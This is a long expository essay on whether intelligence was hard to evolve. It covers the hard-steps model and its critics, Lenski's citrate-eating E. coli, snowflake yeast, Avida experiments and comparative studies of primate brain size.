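The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, overwhelmingly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilizations like ours. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that factor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that the assumption would reverse their result. They are reluctant to adopt it because it would also make us practically certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite. That is a serious drawback, and any forecast that depends on the assumption comes mostly from it rather than from the biological evidence.

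### Evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee

Under the self-sampling assumption, we cannot infer from our existence how hard each step was, so we need evidence that observers would not find automatically. Shulman and Bostrom look for it in convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever intelligence requires for us to be here, but we could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so their intelligence is evidence of this kind.

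The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These examples, along with elephants, make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a brain like a crow's.

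They leave open how hard the earlier and later steps were. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that mattered later. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached a human level of intelligence, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never have been extended that far. But the absence of a second such species is weak evidence that the later steps were hard, because the first species to get there may occupy the niche and prevent others from evolving.

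Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, 4.4 billion years into Earth's habitable window. The step model then gives a less than 1 percent chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contains at most one hard step, and they consider the evidence as a whole moderate support for the claim that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. But the dates put no limit on how hard that one step could have been. Their evidence is strongest for the stretch between the intelligence of worms and that of crows, while a forecast of human-level AI also depends on how hard it was to get from there to human intelligence.

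### Unique events that may not have been improbable

Another reason to call a step hard is that it seems to have happened only once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues examine the five most commonly proposed steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025): the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that all five may have been likely, given the right conditions and enough time.

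Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out. The ancestor of all plants and most algae acquired its photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, its fossils would probably not have revealed a second origin.

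The first lineage to evolve an innovation may also prevent others from repeating it. It can fill the niche and outcompete newcomers, or change the environment. The earliest life probably needed oxygen-free conditions, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air. A new kind of life would now have little chance of getting started, even if the first one arose easily.

Mills and colleagues suggest a reason for the delay that Carter could not think of. Judging by the highest settlements on Earth, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals need much less, but the atmosphere lacked even that for roughly the first half of Earth's history. On this view, we arrived late because Earth could not support us until recently, and intelligence may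 have evolved fairly quickly once it could.

The explanation works better for some of the five steps than for others. Oxygen cannot explain the dates of the first two, which happened when the air contained almost no oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis could not evolve until the oceans cooled, but many climate modelers doubt that the early oceans were hot. There was enough oxygen for eukaryotes by about 2.2 billion years ago, yet the earliest evidence of them is at least 300 million years younger. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that atmospheres with as much oxygen as ours may rarely form in the time available, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

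Late oxygen also doesn't show that human intelligence was easy to evolve. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, a single hard step would happen on average 700 million years after the window opened. Ours happened after 400 million, which is unremarkable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen and for land vertebrates. Fast rates became more plausible, but the model still assigned more than 60 percent of the probability to rates that give intelligent life less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. The 60 percent figure again depends on the starting assumptions. Late oxygen removes Carter's reason for thinking there must have been a hard step, but the dates are still compatible with one.

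### Hanson's reply

Hanson distinguishes four kinds of step in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, his reply to Mills and colleagues. Only the third kind can be a hard step in Carter's sense.

| Kind of step | What happens | Effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Enable | The surroundings change and make the step possible | The step cannot come before the change |
| Delay | A process runs for a roughly fixed time | Less time remains for the other steps |
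| Try-try | Evolution keeps searching, with a constant chance of success per year | If the step is hard, it adds one to n |
| Try-once | The system settles into a good or bad state and stays there | None, however improbable the good state was |

Hanson grants that any of the known steps might have waited for conditions such as oxygen. But he argues that without hard try-try steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between the steps to be roughly equal and about as long as the time Earth has left. He adds that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilizations that expand and become visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies, so something on the way to them must be extremely improbable. Without try-try steps, it would have to be a try-once step, such as a planet forming with the right mass and composition. Mills and colleagues mention that possibility,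 but Hanson thinks they treat such steps as modest obstacles.

The equal gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The model predicts that the gaps are equal when averaged over many planets, but vary a great deal on any one planet, like the pieces of a line cut at random. For the five steps that Mills and colleagues examine, the shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion. If five hard steps fell in a window of 5.4 billion years, the chance that all four gaps between them last at least half a billion years is only about one in ten. Earth's history is, if anything, slightly more regular than the model predicts. This may be partly due to how the steps were chosen, since Hanson and Watson proposed even spacing as one criterion for recognizing a hard step.

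The match with the remaining time is harder to dismiss. If oxygen determined the timing, we still need to explain why filling the air with it took billions of years rather than millions or trillions. Mills and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether Earth's oxygenation was fast, typical or slow.

### Observations that would separate the two models

Other planets could provide the missing comparison. If Mills and colleagues are right, most Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen in their atmospheres, and younger ones should show signs of life without much oxygen. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of any life should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have life but very few should have oxygen. That last pattern could also occur if photosynthesis is common but geology usually keeps oxygen from building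 up, so it would not show that the obstacle was biological. Oxygen on many planets would be strong evidence against hard steps up to that point, but astronomers would need to find signs of technology to learn how hard it is to get from there to intelligence.

Finding a second independent origin of life or of eukaryotes on Earth would rule out that the step was extremely hard. Not finding one would not settle much, because Mills and colleagues expect most of the evidence to have disappeared. They propose working out more exactly what each innovation required and when Earth first met those requirements. If innovations repeatedly appeared soon after their requirements were met, this would favor their model, whereas long and irregular waits would favor Hanson's.

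Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test. They last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. With four hard steps, the chance of success grows as T⁴, so a planet that stayed habitable that long would be more than a billion times as likely as Earth to produce observers. If such planets were common, and we are typical observers, we should expect to be living on one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets of red dwarfs will prove unsuitable for complex life. Hanson and colleagues instead suggest that we live around a Sun-like star so early in the universe's history because expanding civilizations will fill most of space long before the red dwarfs burn out, leaving no room for newcomers. If they are right, habitable planets around red dwarfs would not be evidence against hard steps.

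## Experiments that run evolution again

Biologists can restart evolution on a small scale in a flask, change one condition while keeping the others the same, and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, that condition was critical to the outcome, at least in that flask. Fossils cannot show this because they record only one history, and nobody has found a second planet with life to compare it with.

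In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized the idea of rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again from some point in the distant past. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Gould thought evolution was full of contingency, meaning that its outcomes depended on chance events earlier in its history. Another paleontologist, Simon Conway Morris, cites the many known cases of convergence as evidence that replays would turn out much alike. *Replaying evolution* (Blount 2017) quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

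Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould sometimes imagined restarting the tape from exactly the same state and sometimes imagined changing a small detail at the outset. The difference matters because an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be predictable, if the earlier event nearly always happens. For example, in the bacteria studied in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, many mutations were useful only after certain others had occurred, yet separate populations adapted in strikingly similar ways.

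Similar forms sometimes evolve more than once in nature. On each of the large Caribbean islands, small lizards called anoles have evolved into similar types, such as short-legged ones that live on twigs and long-legged ones that run along the ground. A twig anole's closest relatives are usually other types of anole on its own island, so the types evolved separately on each island. Unlike with the lizards, biologists can keep a full record of how bacteria evolve and can give them different pasts to see what changes.

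### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.7 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria survive, so the team can thaw them years later and either grow them in competition with their descendants or restart evolution from that point.

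All twelve populations live under the same conditions, so any differences between them come from chance. Mutations occur at random, and even a very useful one disappears if its carrier is among the 99 percent left behind. In spite of this, the populations have evolved in much the same direction. All of them now have larger cells that grow faster, and useful mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection*, a typical population became about 70 percent fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed from each other by only a few percent. (Fitness here means how fast the bacteria multiply in competition with their ancestor.)

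Unlike the others, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, the acid in orange juice, when oxygen is present. The broth contains glucose as food and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which is left over from a 1950 recipe that used it to make penicillin deadlier to bacteria. *E. coli* can normally feed on citrate only without oxygen, because when oxygen is present it doesn't make CitT, the protein that carries citrate into the cell. For years, the bacteria in the experiment couldn't use the citrate in their broth.

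In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, one flask turned much cloudier than the others because its bacteria had begun to eat the citrate. Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in the laboratory, searched the frozen samples and found the first citrate eaters at generation 31,500, where they made up 0.5 percent of the population, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. None of the other eleven populations has acquired the ability since.

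### Replays from frozen ancestors

The long wait had two plausible explanations. The ability might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. In that case, bacteria thawed from an early sample should be as likely to evolve the ability as bacteria from a late one. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this population, which would make bacteria from late samples more likely to evolve it.

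Blount, Chris Borland and Lenski published the results of these replays in 2008. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and even then it was very rare. The researchers concluded that at least one earlier mutation had made the change more likely.

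The replays could not show which mutation that was or how it helped. The final change was easier to find. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced it to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication put a copy of the bacteria's existing gene for CitT next to a promoter, a piece of DNA that switches on the gene beside it. This promoter is active when oxygen is present.

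At first the bacteria could use only a little of the citrate. CitT brings in a molecule of citrate by expelling a smaller molecule, such as succinate, which is also food. A later mutation switched on another carrier protein, DctA, which brings the succinate back in. By about generation 33,000, bacteria with both changes could consume all the citrate in the broth every day.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then investigated why this had taken so long. They inserted a switched-on gene for CitT into the ancestor and into strains from different dates. They grew each altered strain in competition with a nearly identical one without the switched-on gene and measured which multiplied faster. The table gives the results for the lineage that eventually evolved the ability.

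| Strains tested | Effect of switching on CitT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onward | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Switching on CitT probably helped even the ancestor slightly. But early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers would have outcompeted any citrate eaters. By generation 10,000, the lineage had acquired mutations that made CitT harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and by then few large improvements on glucose remained. An advantage of 2.4 percent was now enough for the weak citrate eaters to survive until a mutation switched on DctA.

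One of the mutations that prepared the way for eating citrate was probably in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps the cell process its food. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, this mutation helped save the first citrate eaters from extinction. Researchers directly tested whether it was critical by removing it from the earliest known citrate eater, and the duplication became very harmful.

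Much of the delay, however, came from causes common to all twelve populations rather than from luck. In all twelve, improvement on glucose slowed down and mutations arose in *nadR*, the gene that Leon and colleagues suspect made CitT harmful. Mutations in *gltA* are less common. Among the populations that kept the ancestor's low mutation rate, they have lasted in only one besides the citrate eaters' own. That may partly explain why the citrate eaters evolved where they did, but it has yet to be shown.

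### The same change within weeks

In 1982, long before Lenski's bacteria changed, Barry Hall obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in about two weeks while looking for something else. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) suspected that Lenski's bacteria took much longer because they were moved to fresh broth every day. In some of their own flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth and moved the bacteria to fresh broth once a week.

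The researchers obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. Counting in generations exaggerates the speed, because the bacteria spent most of each week starving instead of dividing. Even so, this took weeks or months instead of fifteen years. They sequenced four of the mutants and found the same kinds of change as in Lenski's population. The bacteria had made extra copies of the gene for CitT, and a rearrangement of their DNA had then placed the gene beside an active promoter.

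Van Hofwegen and colleagues argue that the delay was an artifact of Lenski's procedure. Under daily transfers, a cell with extra copies of the gene has an advantage only in the hours after the glucose runs out. When fresh glucose arrives the next day, the extra copies are a burden, and the cell's descendants tend to disappear. A week without glucose gives such cells time to multiply, which makes it more likely that one of them will undergo the rearrangement.

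Lenski's strain also had a defect that kept it from making DctA, so it needed an extra mutation to recover its succinate. *E. coli* B, the group it belongs to, has this defect, but the common laboratory strain K-12 does not. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, predict that if Lenski had chosen K-12, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have started eating citrate quickly.

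They also calculate that if one cell in 10⁵ switches on CitT and one in 10⁹ acquires the mutation that gets around the defect, one cell in 10¹⁴ should have both. They estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells lived during the first 33,000 generations and conclude that a single success should be expected without any special history.

The calculation has problems. Each daily transfer moves about 3 million cells, so twelve populations would have produced roughly 2 × 10¹³ cells in that time, which makes a single success a little lucky but not surprising. More seriously, the calculation assumes that two independent mutations occurred in one cell, but weak citrate eaters had already multiplied before the mutation that switched on DctA made them strong. If every cell had the same chance, the replays should also have succeeded as often from early samples as from late ones, and they did not.

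Leon and colleagues reply that the fast experiments cannot test for contingency in Lenski's flasks. A starving cell benefits from any access to citrate, whatever other mutations it carries. CitT slows the cell's growth on glucose, but that doesn't matter if its competitors aren't growing at all. Long starvation would therefore hide any effect of earlier mutations, even if those mutations had been decisive under daily transfers.

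This reply seems right, and the fast experiments were also less successful with Lenski's own strain. In broth with as much citrate as Lenski's, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 produced citrate eaters within nine weeks, compared with 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain. Five of those six mutants arose in broth with glycerol, and only one in broth with glucose, which Lenski's bacteria eat. None of the six progressed beyond using citrate weakly. Even so, Van Hofwegen and colleagues refuted the stronger claim, which many readers had taken from the long-term experiment, that the ability to eat citrate is inherently very hard for *E. coli* to evolve.

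Both sides accept that the change needs the same two carrier proteins. They disagree about whether earlier mutations were critical, and these may be critical under daily transfers but not under weekly ones. Running K-12 through Lenski's exact procedure would show how much of the delay came from the defect in his strain. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also suggest thawing samples from all twelve populations and giving them longer periods without glucose, to see whether the other eleven have kept the potential to change.

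The dispute shows the risk of inferring from a historical record how long a change takes. Someone with only the record of Lenski's twelve flasks could reasonably have concluded that this change takes *E. coli* tens of thousands of generations. The hard-steps model likewise gives each step its own expected waiting time, but here the wait depended heavily on the strain and on how often researchers changed the broth, and it was much less predictable than the genes involved.

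### How often outcomes repeat

Populations in these experiments usually evolve alike, and the citrate eaters are the most famous exception. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that started out identical and lived under the same conditions usually improved by similar amounts. Their bodies and behavior were less alike, and their mutations were even less alike. The populations often differed more when researchers moved them to new conditions.

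Some of the studies gave populations different histories and then the same task. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and fed them maltose, another sugar, instead of glucose. At first, some grew on it far better than others. After 1,000 generations on maltose, most of the difference had disappeared. But the effects of history are harder for selection to erase when populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye, which has no beak, uses a long finger.

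Gould and Conway Morris are therefore both partly right, and how right each is depends on the level of detail. A biologist who has seen one of Lenski's populations adapt to glucose can predict fairly well how fit another will become, but not which mutations it will have. Gould's own claim was about whether a particular species, *Homo sapiens*, would evolve again over hundreds of millions of years, and no experiment comes close to testing that.

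### Yeast that evolved into clusters

The origin of multicellular animals is one of the five proposed hard steps that Mills and colleagues examined. William Ratcliff and colleagues have studied how multicellularity might begin. They grew baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, let it settle before each transfer to fresh broth, and transferred only the yeast at the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favored any mutation that kept cells together. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* recounts that snowflake-shaped clusters took over after a few transfers.

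*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that single-celled yeast can evolve into clusters in as little as seven days. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* is enough, because it keeps new cells attached to their mothers. When a cluster grows too large, physical strain breaks off a branch, which grows into a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the cell at its base, so they are nearly identical genetically and there is little evolutionary conflict between them. Mutations therefore tend to make whole clusters differ, and selection can favor the better clusters. These properties all follow from the cluster's snowflake shape, so they did not have to be selected for separately.

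*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports the same result in a dairy yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Under the same procedure, all ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations. However, many yeasts can already clump together, and even the starting strain clumped a little. Organisms without that background may not evolve clusters as easily.

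Growing large took much longer. By 2023, after 400 to 600 transfers, snowflake yeast had become visible to the naked eye. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes clusters 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestor. To grow this large and tough, the yeast had to pack its cells less tightly, strengthen the bonds between mother and daughter cells, and entangle its branches so that breaking a single bond no longer split the cluster.

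The same paper compares snowflakes with "floc" yeast, whose cells form groups by sticking to whatever cells are nearby. Floc can become large more easily, simply by becoming stickier. But many biologists think groups of cells descended from one cell, like snowflakes, are a better starting point for complex bodies, so floc may be less likely to evolve them. The experiment was too short to test this.

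These results are strong evidence that the first step from single cells to clusters can be easy, given a suitable cell and steady pressure to be large. They are weak evidence of how long the natural transition to animals should have taken. The yeast already had the complex type of cell that animals are made of, which may have been hard to evolve. Its clusters don't have muscles, nerves or a gut, and larger, tougher clusters aren't necessarily closer to having them.

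The pressure was artificial too. In nature, being large might help cells escape predators or survive harsh conditions, but nobody knows how often such pressures were strong and steady enough to have the same effect. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, which also used snowflake yeast, stresses that settling is not meant to copy any particular natural pressure. The study used it because it selects directly for size.

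### Digital organisms and the value of halfway stages

Computer programs can evolve too, and they leave a complete record. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a system called Avida, in which short programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for computing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, descended from a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself.

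Programs earned extra computing time by performing logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations, called EQU, marks every position where two strings match. To perform it, a program had to use its only logic instruction, "not and", at least five times and combine the results correctly. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

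When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU did, none of 50 managed it, although those populations tried out more different programs on average. Chance can hardly explain such a large difference. (It doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve without the simpler operations. If the chance were 5 percent per run, all fifty runs would still fail about 8 percent of the time.)

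Lenski and colleagues then ran 36 more versions of the experiment, each time removing the rewards for one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once in every version, and in 124 of 360 populations altogether. Rewards for simpler operations were therefore critical, but EQU didn't depend on any particular one of those operations. A historian with the record of only one successful population would see which simpler operations came before EQU, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were necessary.

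The experiment also showed that a harmful mutation can be essential to a later advance, which is even harder to guess from a record of successes. In one population that the researchers followed in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each a change from parent to offspring. Eighteen of those steps were harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU too.

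Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an operation that programs could build from other useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, because it holds that complex features arise from simpler ones that were themselves useful. This is a good answer for what Avida shows, which is that random mutation and selection can build something complex when there are useful stages along the way. But a computer program cannot settle whether the eye or the human brain had such stages, because that is a question about animals.

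The researchers also set the generous rewards, and increased them with the difficulty of each operation, a rule that nature doesn't have. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a later version of Avida in which parasites attack programs that perform the same operations as they do. How much an operation benefits a program then depends partly on the other organisms, which is more like life outside a computer, though people still wrote the rules.

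### What reruns cannot reach

Lenski's bacteria have passed through more than 65,000 generations. Van Hofwegen and colleagues note that the same number of human generations would take over a million years. Even so, 65,000 generations is very few compared with the history of life. A dozen flasks would almost certainly miss a change that happens once in a million flasks, and a truly hard step would be much rarer. Experiments can therefore show that a supposedly hard change is easy under some conditions, but when the change doesn't appear, they can't show whether it needs a century or a billion years.

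Flask experiments also leave out most of what happens to a species in nature. In Lenski's experiment, the environment never changes, no newcomers arrive, and the bacteria don't have sex. Jablonski (2017) emphasizes rare events over long timescales, including mass extinctions, which can remove well-adapted species and give others an opportunity. Bacteria and yeast also develop very simply and don't learn from each other, so reruns of their evolution can't test explanations of the human brain or culture that depend on learning.

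People who design reruns usually know what they hope to see. Ratcliff and colleagues wanted clusters, so they selected for sinking, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues wanted citrate eaters, so they starved bacteria that had citrate available. Success under such conditions shows that a trait can evolve, but not that it would have evolved soon in nature. The citrate eaters in Lenski's flask are better evidence about timing, because nobody set out to produce them, and they took fifteen years to appear. For forecasts about technology, the artificial conditions may matter less, since engineers also select with a goal in mind. Measuring how much their foresight speeds them up would take experiments with human inventors.

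## Comparative data and simulations: why the human brain grew

The human brain roughly tripled in size over about four million years. The increase began from the australopithecines, who walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. It happened in only one lineage, and no one can repeat it in a laboratory. A large brain also has a disadvantage. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that the brain grows so fast in childhood that it seems to delay the growth of the body, which leaves children small and vulnerable for longer than other young apes.

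Most explanations of why the benefits of a large brain outweighed its drawbacks belong to one of four groups. Ecological explanations emphasize food: fruit is harder to find than leaves, and hunting or digging up tubers takes skill. Social explanations emphasize other members of the species, whom an individual must cooperate with, outwit or form alliances against. This could become an arms race if everyone's rivals keep getting cleverer. In cultural explanations, large brains were an advantage because they let people learn from others and store what they learned. Life-history explanations emphasize a long childhood, which gives time to learn, and a long adulthood, which gives time to benefit from that learning. These explanations overlap. For example, a girl who spends years learning from her grandmother how to find tubers fits at least the ecological, cultural and life-history explanations.

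### Comparing living primates

Biologists have mostly tested these ideas by comparing species. If fruit-eating primates tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same weight, that is some evidence for the ecological explanation. The comparison has to allow for body size, because large animals have large brains, and for shared ancestry. Ten closely related monkeys with big brains and big groups may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and so count for little more than a single observation. The usual method, phylogenetic generalized least squares, is a regression that uses the family tree to estimate how similar two species should be because they are related, and gives less weight to resemblances between close relatives.

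In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. He found no such link with ecological measures such as the share of fruit in the diet. Stout (2018) recalls that this result convinced many skeptics that social life was almost the only cause of brain growth in primates. In 2017, however, DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported that diet rather than group size predicted brain size.

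Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, investigated how such contradictions arise. They took 40 primate species and six common predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, life span, the rate of innovation (new behavior), and the percentage of fruit in the diet. Six predictors can be combined in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways. The researchers ran all 63 regressions for the size of the whole brain and again for the neocortex, always including female body weight. Each predictor appears in 32 of the 63. The table shows in how many of these it was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relation less than 5 percent of the time. (It omits the number of males, for which the paper's figures are inconsistent.)

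| Predictor | Whole brain: significant in | Neocortex: significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Females in group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Life span | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Age at female maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The p-value for the number of females can depend heavily on which other predictors are in the regression. When the regression for the whole brain included all five other predictors, the p-value was 0.017, which most journals would accept as a finding. When a regression on the same data included only age at maturity and innovation, it was 0.54, which looks like no relation.

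This can happen because the predictors vary together. For example, primates that mature late also tend to live long, so a regression on 40 species can hardly separate the two effects. Body weight alone also accounts for 94 percent of the variation in brain size, which leaves little for the other predictors to explain.

The results are somewhat less chaotic than the counts make them look. In the six regressions where fruit failed to predict the size of the whole brain, it failed narrowly, with p-values no higher than 0.061. The number of females always predicted the size of the neocortex. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which part of the brain researchers measure. This still counts against a single cause, because the two measures support opposite explanations even though the neocortex makes up much of a primate's brain. Wartel and colleagues are also wary of the result for females,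 since researchers have tested so many variables against the same few brains that some were bound to look significant.

Changing the data had similar effects. When the team repeated the 2017 analysis with updated figures for diet and group size, diet stopped being significant. When they kept the original figures but used different brain measurements, group size became significant and diet no longer was.

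They also recalculated Dunbar's number, the estimate that the human brain can cope with a social group of about 150. Dunbar had obtained it by extending the primate trend to a brain of human size. With more data and an allowance for shared ancestry, the estimate fell to 22. The 95 percent prediction interval, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, ran from a millionth of a person to about 310 million people. So 22 is no better a guide than 150, and the primate trend is practically useless for estimating the size of human groups.

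Newer studies tend to find a role for both diet and social life. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached that conclusion with a larger sample. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) found consistent associations with diet in primates and some evidence for social life too. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) found that body mass, daily travel distance and population density best predicted brain size in 16 species. When the researchers left out one species at a time, distance lost its significance in one of the 16 trials and density in four, so the evidence for a social effect depends on a few species.

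Even a stable correlation would not show what caused brains to grow. Living in large groups may favor large brains, but larger brains may also be what allows animals to live in such groups. Similarly, a big brain may require a rich diet without having evolved because of one. The causes of brain growth in other primates also might not explain its growth in humans.

### A model of growing up

McElreath compares the problem to understanding racing cars. Someone who correlated engine size with weight and shape across many cars would learn little about why designers build them as they do. They would learn more by using the laws of physics to calculate which combination of engine, weight and shape wins races.

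González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, took a similar approach to the brain. They modeled a population of females. Each has a limited supply of energy at every age, which she divides between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and skills bring in more energy. Genes control how she divides the energy, and the researchers looked for a division that no rare mutant could improve on. They took their figures for how much energy tissue needs mostly from measurements of real people.

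A female uses her skills on four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, and with a partner against another pair. Leaving aside help from her mother, her chance of success is

c / (c + d),

where c is her competence and d is the difficulty. Suppose both are 1, so that she succeeds half the time. If she doubles her competence at finding food alone, her chance rises to two thirds, because the difficulty stays the same. In a contest with a rival, d is the rival's competence. Once the whole population has doubled its competence, she is back to winning half the time, and everyone has a more expensive brain to feed.

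The researchers tried mixtures of the four challenges and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The mixture that best matched *Homo sapiens* was 60 percent solitary challenges against nature, 30 percent cooperative ones, 10 percent contests between pairs and no contests between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the 1.31 observed in women.

These percentages don't measure how much each challenge contributed to the brain's growth. More cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own. Rivalry between individuals could enlarge the brain, but it left bodies smaller than ours, and too much of it could make brain growth so disadvantageous that females stopped growing their brains and reproduced early instead. González-Forero and Gardner concluded that ecological challenges drove the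 growth.

But hard ecological challenges alone were not enough to match our species. The returns from learning also had to diminish slowly, so that a young person who already had many skills could still get noticeably more food by learning another. The researchers suggest that culture could have this effect, because a skilled person can keep learning from what the rest of the population knows. But the model doesn't include culture, only a curve with the shape that culture might produce, so McElreath considers any link to the cultural explanation speculative.

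The comparison with social explanations was also uneven. Nine of the model's parameters, including the energy that learning and memory require, had no direct measurements. The researchers chose values within reasonable ranges that made the model reproduce human growth when all the challenges were ecological, then kept those values fixed when they added social challenges. If they had included social challenges when choosing the values, the social explanations might have looked better, so the results count against those explanations but do not refute them.

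### Growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reanalyses the same model with new mathematics. The earlier version calculated only where evolution would end, whereas the new one follows it step by step. Starting from ancestors of australopithecine size, the adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Part of the increase from the ancestral size happens at once, when the ancestors face the new conditions and before any genes change. The paper concludes, surprisingly, that selection acts directly only on ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs mature, and never on the brain.

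A trait is under direct selection if changing it alone would change how many offspring the animal leaves. Two traits are genetically correlated if the mutations that increase one also tend to increase the other. Suppose a farmer breeds only from the hens that lay the largest eggs, and the genes for large eggs also make large hens. Over the generations the hens will get bigger, as a by-product of direct selection on egg size.

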